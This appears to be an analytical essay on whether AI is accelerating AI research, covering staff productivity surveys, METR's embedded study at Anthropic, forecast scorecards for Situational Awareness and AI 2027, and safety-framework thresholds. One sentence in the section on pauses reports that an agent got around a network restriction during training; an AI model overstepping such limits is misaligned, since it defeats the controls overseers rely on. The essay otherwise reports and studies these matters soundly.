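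People then become the bottleneck in other parts of the work. At Anthropic, Claude began writing code faster than engineers could review it, and staff had far more new ideas and prototypes than they could follow up.

### What employees say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff have reported steadily larger gains. In one of the company's system cards, the documents that AI developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, heavy users of AI gave a median estimate of 2x and an average above 3x, as the forum commenter wunan reports. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams gave a median of about 4x for Mythos Preview. By October, users of the company's best internal model put their gain at about 12x, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

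These numbers are probably too high. Anthropic thought the true figure in March was somewhat below 4x. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence, because of the survey's sample size and framing and because people are bad at answering such questions accurately. The October figure came from informal Slack polls. METR called it very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), since people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the company. The upward trend may still be real if staff exaggerate by about the same factor each time.

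Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up individual workers would be much larger than the resulting speedup in AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if everyone worked four times as fast, AI would improve only 1.75 times as fast, because compute would not increase along with labour. The essay's low-confidence guess is that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast overall and 1.75 times as fast in research engineering. A true 4x speedup would have moved the essay's median forecast for an automated coder from four years away to 1.3 years away.

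### Public benchmarks

Benchmarks come closer to measuring the overall pace, but they can't separate AI's help from other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People made that change in method when AI could do little research.

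The best public models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at a steady rate since 2024, faster than before. Epoch AI put this rate at about 14 points a year for the two years to September 2026. If AI's help with research grew a great deal during those two years, either something else slowed down by a similar amount or the gains had not yet reached public models.

The lengths of tasks that AI can complete show a similar pattern. They have been doubling about every four months, compared with seven months in the earlier trend, according to Anthropic. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. The length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so these three models show no sign of acceleration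 during the period when AI began to write most of Anthropic's code. Later models can't settle whether progress has accelerated, because METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

Benchmark trends also reflect increased spending. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and at a yearly rate of 8x in early 2026. Companies can spend this revenue on compute and researchers, and the resulting progress counts towards observed acceleration but not towards the research multiplier.

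### Naam's case that the feedback is weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, doubted that a rapid takeoff was near. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it was to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists his main arguments. He argued that public measures of progress showed no acceleration and that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short stretches of research. He also expected that each improvement in AI would speed up research less than the one before, and that further acceleration would need exponentially more compute and money.

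Naam estimates the current strength of the feedback at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 means self-sustaining. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives about 0.26 for a twofold gain in staff productivity and 0.56 for a fourfold gain, which they consider very unlikely. Naam is more pessimistic, but their lower figure is not far from his. Two members of Cunningham's group write in a METR note that the most uncertain relationship in the calibration is the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress.

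In a later essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam adds that running more agents in parallel helps them work faster much more than it helps them solve harder problems. A large group can finish many problems sooner, but in the experiments he reviews, its advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear. He concedes that the experimental data are thin and that better ways of dividing up the work could change the result.

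*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's argument with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's reason to expect a sudden change. AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous mathematical problems in about three years. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because many discoveries in both mainly require persistence. The comparison works best for research whose answers a computer can quickly check.

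Naam's estimate is about whether acceleration will continue, so it is compatible with a sizeable speed-up today. His claim that progress had not accelerated was the easiest to test, and new data contradicted it within two months, at least for one company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic to find out whether its progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and spending on running AI agents. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they also interviewed about 15 key employees. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x).

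The result depends on three models in METR's data that the public had not seen, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Zvi acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. This explains how Naam and METR could reach opposite conclusions from similar indexes.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In its August risk report, it wrote that AI made research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the August report understated the acceleration. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of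 at least 1.5x but found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. In the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7x. METR's 1.9x is higher because it adds data on unreleased models, according to Infobae, so the difference does not show that progress accelerated in the weeks between the two estimates.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but it is much less certain of this than of the acceleration itself. People at Anthropic told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers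 and that AI did little work entirely on its own.

The benchmarks may also exaggerate the change. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the benchmarks consist of tasks that software or a language model can grade, and that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. According to Infobae, METR also points out that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret what they had seen.

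The researchers David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were also sceptical. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, critics pointed to the lack of public evidence and observed that spending on compute was growing even faster than AI ability. METR's finding about training compute answers only part of the objection about compute, because a company can also spend more on experiments and on running its AI agents. The agents' compute is part of the cost of AI help, so its effects can reasonably be counted as AI's contribution. But if Anthropic had bought many more chips for experiments, its human researchers would also have made faster progress, and this should not count towards the research multiplier.

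Outsiders can't easily check how METR dealt with this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing what drives the speed-up would have helped others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it relies on companies for access, which some critics think weakens it as a check on them. However, METR's team had not expected the result, and Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, as Zvi notes.

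### The extrapolation to superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year," Mother Jones reports. One could get such a result by assuming that the latest two years' worth of progress took one year and that each further block of the same size takes half as long as the one before. The next block would take six months, the one after that three, and an unlimited number of blocks would fit into 12 months.

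The public data show one change of pace, around October 2025, after which the scores rise about twice as steeply. They don't establish that the time keeps halving. If the feedback were already compounding strongly, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of scores from a few models is too little to tell whether the line is just steeper or is starting to curve upward, and AI's growing share of the acceleration might be the first sign of a curve. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks during the project and was not confident. Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

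### Where this puts present systems

METR's figures are for observed acceleration. Placing Anthropic on the 1.5x to 3x scale requires removing from them both the acceleration that AI did not cause and the progress that comes from growth in compute.

Suppose that software and compute each contributed half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025, and call the total pace 1. If the pace is now 2 and compute still contributes 0.5, software contributes 1.5. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, software would have contributed 0.7 without AI. The research multiplier is then 1.5/0.7, or about 2.1. The table shows the same calculation for METR's whole range and for different assumptions about AI's share.

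| Observed acceleration | AI caused 50% of it | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.6x |
| 2x | 1.5x | 2.1x | 3x |
| 3x | 1.7x | 2.8x | 5x |

The middle value is slightly below the 2.4x implied by the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 1.7x overall speed-up. The 2.4x figure assumes software would still make up half of progress without AI, whereas here other causes have raised its share to 58%.

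As a rough check, Redwood Research's conversion from labour to progress implies that if AI speeds up overall progress by about 1.7x, staff should be nearly four times as productive. That productivity figure is a third of what users of Anthropic's best model reported in October, and people could well overestimate their own speed by that much. It is also far higher than the same essay's guess of 1.55x for earlier in the year, so either AI's help grew very quickly over the summer or one of the two estimates is wrong.

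The multiplier could be wrong in several other ways. Researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI would give a higher multiplier. It would also be higher if progress by human researchers alone would have slowed because ideas were getting harder to find. It would be lower if the benchmarks exaggerate progress on messy work, or if more experiment compute explains part of what METR attributes to AI. The last two errors seem more serious because they concern the evidence that outsiders can't check.

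A multiplier of about 2 is therefore a reasonable central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, and anything from 1.4x to 2.8x is quite plausible. It could be near 1 only if METR is wrong about either the acceleration or its main cause. A value well above 3 would be hard to reconcile with people still leading most of the research and AI mostly assisting them.

No comparable estimate exists for other companies. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how much its models had improved at predicting text during pretraining and asked other developers to do the same. Such figures could help outsiders track one part of algorithmic progress, but they would show only observed acceleration. For ordinary software companies, the rise of at most 30% in releases suggests that the gain in finished work is still below 1.5x.

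## How phased timelines are tested against events

A research multiplier of about 2, the central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, fits all three views of takeoff. The views differ on how soon the multiplier will reach 3, 5 or 10. A phased forecast gives dates or speeds for these intermediate steps, so people can check it years before superintelligence is due.

The check works best on steps that the forecaster defined precisely and that people with other views don't also expect. Many predictions are too vague or too widely shared. A prediction that AI will do much of the research by 2027 fits almost any outcome, and everyone in this debate expected coding models to improve in 2026. Even when a forecast gets an early phase right, that mainly confirms when the transition began and is much weaker evidence of how long it will last.

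### Aschenbrenner's first phase

Aschenbrenner expected a proto-automated engineer with blind spots in other areas for 2026/27. That describes the AI of 2026 well, since it is far better at engineering than at deciding what to investigate. The prediction was a real success, because in early 2024, shortly before he published, the best Claude model managed only software tasks of a few minutes.

He also expected AI to speed up work by 1.5x to 2x. This forecast is harder to grade because he did not specify whose work he meant or how to measure it. If METR's figures are right, Anthropic is near the top of his range. Ordinary software companies are probably below the range, and Anthropic's staff put their own gains far above it. A grader could therefore call the forecast right, too high or too low, depending on the group and measure used. His next stage will be easier to grade, since he expects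 AI to automate more than 90% of research in 2027/28 and progress to be at least three times as fast.

*Situational Awareness* also made predictions about other subjects. In *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside grader judges three of its major predictions to be on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong. The one judged wrong was that open-source models would fade. The grader states in advance what evidence would alter each verdict, which makes it harder to change the standard later.

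### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate a pace for each of the *AI 2027* scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025. A pace of 1x means that events kept to the scenario's schedule, and 0.5x means that they moved half as fast. They average the results within each category and then across categories, which gives an overall pace of about 0.65x.

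| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Two curves, one drawn in error | 1.04x the pace of the correct curve, 0.66x that of the other |
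| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | Behind schedule, by the forecasters' own estimate |

If they had averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They rejected this because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which they consider less informative than direct signs of ability. The reason is sensible, but the grade still depends a lot on how they chose to average the predictions.

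Lifland and Kokotajlo turn the grade into dates by stretching the rest of the scenario. AI 2027 was published in April 2025 and has coding automated 21 months later, around the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace, automating coding would take 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would move from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. They also expect compute and staff to grow more slowly in future. With that adjustment, the takeoff would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

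This method stretches the takeoff from 12 months to 18 before any adjustment, although none of the 2025 data came from a takeoff. Slow progress in 2025 could still be followed by a very fast takeoff once AI did the research, and fast progress could be followed by a long middle phase. The grade is therefore better evidence about when takeoff will start than about how long it will last.

The grade has since risen. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace was more like 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The August grading left out the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, so part of the rise may come from the change in method. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey they chose showed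 no change, and they wonder whether they should have picked a different measure.

The graders of AI 2027 also wrote it, chose how to average the results and estimated the actual speed-up of research themselves. The AI Futures Project told a reader that AI 2027 had set the speed-up for early 2025 too high because METR's first trial with programmers had not yet come out. The low grade on this measure therefore came partly from correcting the starting point. AI 2027 has AI speeding up software research 1.5x in early 2026, as Lifland recalls in the AXRP interview, and 1.9x by the end of the year. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report on Anthropic that AI's contribution, on the same measure, was five months ahead of the scenario.

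Lifland and Kokotajlo do not seem to have been lenient in grading their own forecasts for 2025. An outside reviewer was more generous in *Checking in on AI-2027*, calling the SWE-bench forecast remarkably close. The reviewer cited scores of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September and 80% for Claude Opus 4.1, which Lifland and Kokotajlo had counted at only 74.5%. In a reply, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a reader argued that August was only four months after publication, so being a month late meant progress was 20% to 25% slower than predicted, and the target had still not been met. The reader also found the scenario annoying to evaluate because its authors had described it as faster than their median forecast.

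Other forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual best was 81%. The respondents also expected AI companies to earn only about half the revenue they did. Whether 2025 looks slower or faster than expected therefore depends on which forecast is checked.

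### Working backwards from a date

A forecast that gives only an end date can still have testable consequences. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive had described millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The company gave no intermediate steps apart from some remarks about the share of code that AI would write.

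Greenblatt worked out a timeline to AGI in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a Redwood Research essay from late 2025. He assumed that AGI would finish training at the start of March 2027 and that progress towards it would be fairly smooth. He then compressed the sequence of events in AI 2027 to 60% of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
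| October 2025 | 1.3x | – |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | – | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All or nearly all AI research |

Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance, mainly because it required progress far above METR's trend. He expected research engineers to be about twice as fast by early 2027, with AI completing most tasks that take a full working day.

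The speed-ups have come closer to this schedule than he expected. Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic's research engineers in spring 2026 was 1.75x, almost exactly the schedule's figure for March. By October, METR's results implied, by a rough conversion, that staff were nearly four times as productive. AI's ability to work alone is much further behind the schedule, so engineers can evidently become much faster with AI that still needs a lot of help. The schedule has AI completing 90% of tasks that take a few weeks in September, but that month people at OpenAI still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

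If humans are still doing essential research engineering in early 2027, Anthropic's prediction will be in serious doubt before its date has passed. Greenblatt would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously lacked the predicted abilities at the start of July 2027. But Anthropic never endorsed his milestones, and someone who expected a sudden breakthrough could still be right even if none of them were met.

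### What forecasters expected from an acceleration

For its August 2025 paper *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 18 people how likely a large acceleration was and what would follow from it. Eight were experts on AI forecasting, and ten were superforecasters, people with very accurate forecasting records on general questions.

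METR measured progress by growth in effective compute. Between two models, this is the factor by which a team would have had to multiply the older model's compute to match the newer model using algorithms from the older model's time, given about three months to adapt. For example, if the newer model used twice the compute and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold. Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did from 2018 to 2024.

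This is a threefold acceleration. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. If software normally supplies half of the growth and physical compute keeps its usual pace, the research multiplier would have to be 5. METR's question was therefore about leaving the middle phase, in which research is 1.5x to 3x faster.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that gains from post-training were the most likely to accelerate and that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

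Some participants would have changed their forecasts if AI had shown particular abilities. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The experts' median barely changed, while the superforecasters' moved close to it. Neither group's forecasts changed much if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, because many participants already expected that. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were still much more sceptical.

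AI agents failed at two open-ended research projects in mid-2026, so the first condition does not seem to have been met. METR still found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Doubling the speed of progress apparently does not require AI that can do a month of independent research, although tripling it might.

The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change energy use enormously, whereas many superforecasters expected physical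 limits and human intervention to prevent such a change.

An acceleration in research could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate at tasks with easily checked answers, such as software and mathematics, than at work throughout the economy. A lack of upheaval in energy or employment would therefore be weak evidence that research had not accelerated.

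The study was a small pilot. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, the group was not representative of AI researchers, and on several questions the answers differed by orders of magnitude. Some participants seem to have understood the questions differently. The medians show roughly what a few informed people thought in 2025, and replacing one or two participants could have changed them a lot.

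### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds that call for stronger precautions. Some of these thresholds concern AI research and can serve as working definitions of when the middle phase ends.

Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI. OpenAI set a much higher bar for the "critical" level in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. AI must either work as a superhuman research scientist or produce a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. A lower level requires only that AI help each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind asks whether AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical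 rates. It gives no number, though a version from earlier that year offered 2x as an example. A separate threshold covers AI that can do the whole job of any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost.

If software normally accounts for half of progress, Anthropic's threshold of doubling the overall pace requires a research multiplier of 3, the top of the 1.5x to 3x range. OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold pace requires a multiplier of 9, close to the 10x that Aschenbrenner expected from full automation. A company could pass the first threshold and remain below the second for years. The AI Futures Project interprets METR's report to mean that AI makes overall progress 1.7x as fast, which would put Anthropic just below its threshold.

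These definitions have drawbacks as tests. Each company judges itself, mostly on private data. It also has a reason to attribute an acceleration to something other than AI, because passing a threshold obliges it to take burdensome precautions. Requiring the acceleration to last also delays confirmation. If research runs at five times the old pace for three months, it makes 15 months' worth of progress before anyone can confirm the change.

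### What the three views imply for the next two years

The views differ most clearly in how quickly the multiplier should rise. Suppose the multiplier minus 1 grows exponentially, as Kokotajlo assumed for the speed-up in coding. Going from 1.5x to 3x then takes two doublings, from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 2. With his doubling time of five months, the middle phase lasts ten months. If the phase lasts three years instead, the doubling time is 18 months.

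The table applies these two rates to a multiplier of 2.1 in October 2026. For the third view, it assumes that the multiplier hardly changes.

| | Sharp takeoff | Takeoff softened by a few years | Speed-up stays small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research multiplier, late 2027 | About 7x | About 2.7x | About 2x |
| Research multiplier, late 2028 | Far above 10x | About 3.8x | 2x to 3x |
| Capability trend | Keeps steepening; by late 2027, about four times the pace without AI help | Steepens slowly; by late 2027, about twice the pace without AI help | Roughly straight, or flatter if compute grows more slowly |
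| Research tasks that need humans | Almost none by the end of 2027 | Choosing experiments and judging results; over a third of the original work in late 2027 | Much the same tasks for years, or none if scarce compute is what limits research |

The plausible range for Anthropic's multiplier today is 1.4x to 2.8x. If measurements are no better in late 2027, they should be precise enough to tell 7x from 2x or 2.7x, but not to tell 2x from 2.7x. People may therefore learn within a year whether a sharp takeoff has begun, but choosing between the other two views could take until late 2028 or longer. A low figure in 2027 would also not rule out a sharp takeoff that starts later.

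The share of tasks that need humans is a poor test by itself, because scarce compute could keep the multiplier low even after AI had taken over every task. If AI did every task and the multiplier was still low, that would be strong evidence for that version of the third view.

### Compute, secrecy and pauses

Slower growth in compute can hide an increase in how much AI speeds up research. If software and compute each normally contribute half of progress, a research multiplier of 2 makes the overall pace 1.5 times the normal one. If the multiplier then rises to 2.5 while growth in compute halves, the pace is still 1.5 (1.25 from software and 0.25 from compute). This could easily happen if growth in compute slows as Lifland and Kokotajlo expect. Rapid growth in compute can cause the opposite mistake, making AI seem to speed up research more than before when it doesn't.

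Outsiders also see the evidence late. METR's finding about Anthropic depended on unreleased models, and Greenblatt warned that nobody could promptly settle Anthropic's prediction from public information if the company kept its best models internal. Naam relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published equally detailed figures, whereas METR's report covers only Anthropic. Any difference between their findings may simply reflect companies progressing at different speeds. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI will also allow some form of embedded evaluators, which could eventually make a direct comparison possible.

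The three views differ mainly over whether AI will soon handle projects of weeks or months, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure models on work longer than about 16 hours. New tests will take time to show a trend, and a sharp takeoff might be well under way by then.

The training pauses of 2026 also added calendar time, but the companies stopped for safety and security reasons, so the delay is not evidence that they lacked compute or ideas. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models in late September, after an agent got around a network restriction during training. Anthropic also suspended some riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

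A pause can make a takeoff look softer than the technology would have allowed. Subtracting the pause's full length from the observed timeline would overcorrect, because researchers can keep analysing results and planning experiments while a large training run is on hold. Delayed releases also delay public benchmark scores without necessarily slowing research. Forecasters could state in advance how they will count such interruptions, so that nobody can later blame a large forecasting error on a short pause.

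Lifland and colleagues began explicitly excluding deliberate slowdowns from their forecasts in August 2026. Their earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The older and newer dates are therefore not strictly comparable. If governments or companies did slow AI down for several years, nobody could judge the new forecasts by whether events happened on the predicted dates.

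### The data that would sharpen the test

Many of these problems come from missing figures that AI companies could collect. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill write that the companies released a lot of useful data over the previous six months but could share much more. Their paper with seven other economists lists the data they would like to see. The largest gaps are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided among inputs, and how much AI contributes directly to research, such as the share of technical advances it produces.

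Spending matters because it shows how fast total research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues measure this growth as

$$g_R = S_L\,g_L + S_E\,g_E + S_K\,g_K$$

where $S$ is an input's share of research spending and $g$ its growth rate. The inputs are human researchers (*L*), experiment compute (*E*) and the compute that runs AI researchers (*K*). They found no data at all on the last of these shares.

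Suppose staff and experiment compute triple in a year while the compute used to run AI researchers grows 100-fold. If AI researchers account for 5% of spending, total effort grows 3.6-fold. If they account for 20%, it grows sixfold. With algorithmic efficiency still tripling every year, the returns parameter would be about 0.86 in the first case and 0.61 in the second. The same progress would therefore be considerably weaker evidence for a software explosion if AI researchers accounted for a larger share of spending.

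The economists also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, and efficiency measurements at several model sizes, which would help show whether better algorithms work only with more compute. Total research budgets would also be useful if companies adjusted them for the falling price of computing.

Experiments could measure AI's contribution more directly. A company could randomly assign teams to use either Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compare the results. Under the economists' calibration, acceleration would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive. The company might need many teams to detect a difference that small.

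A company could test whether compute is the bottleneck by randomly varying how much labour and experiment compute its teams receive. This would be expensive, though using AI labour instead of human labour would lower the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
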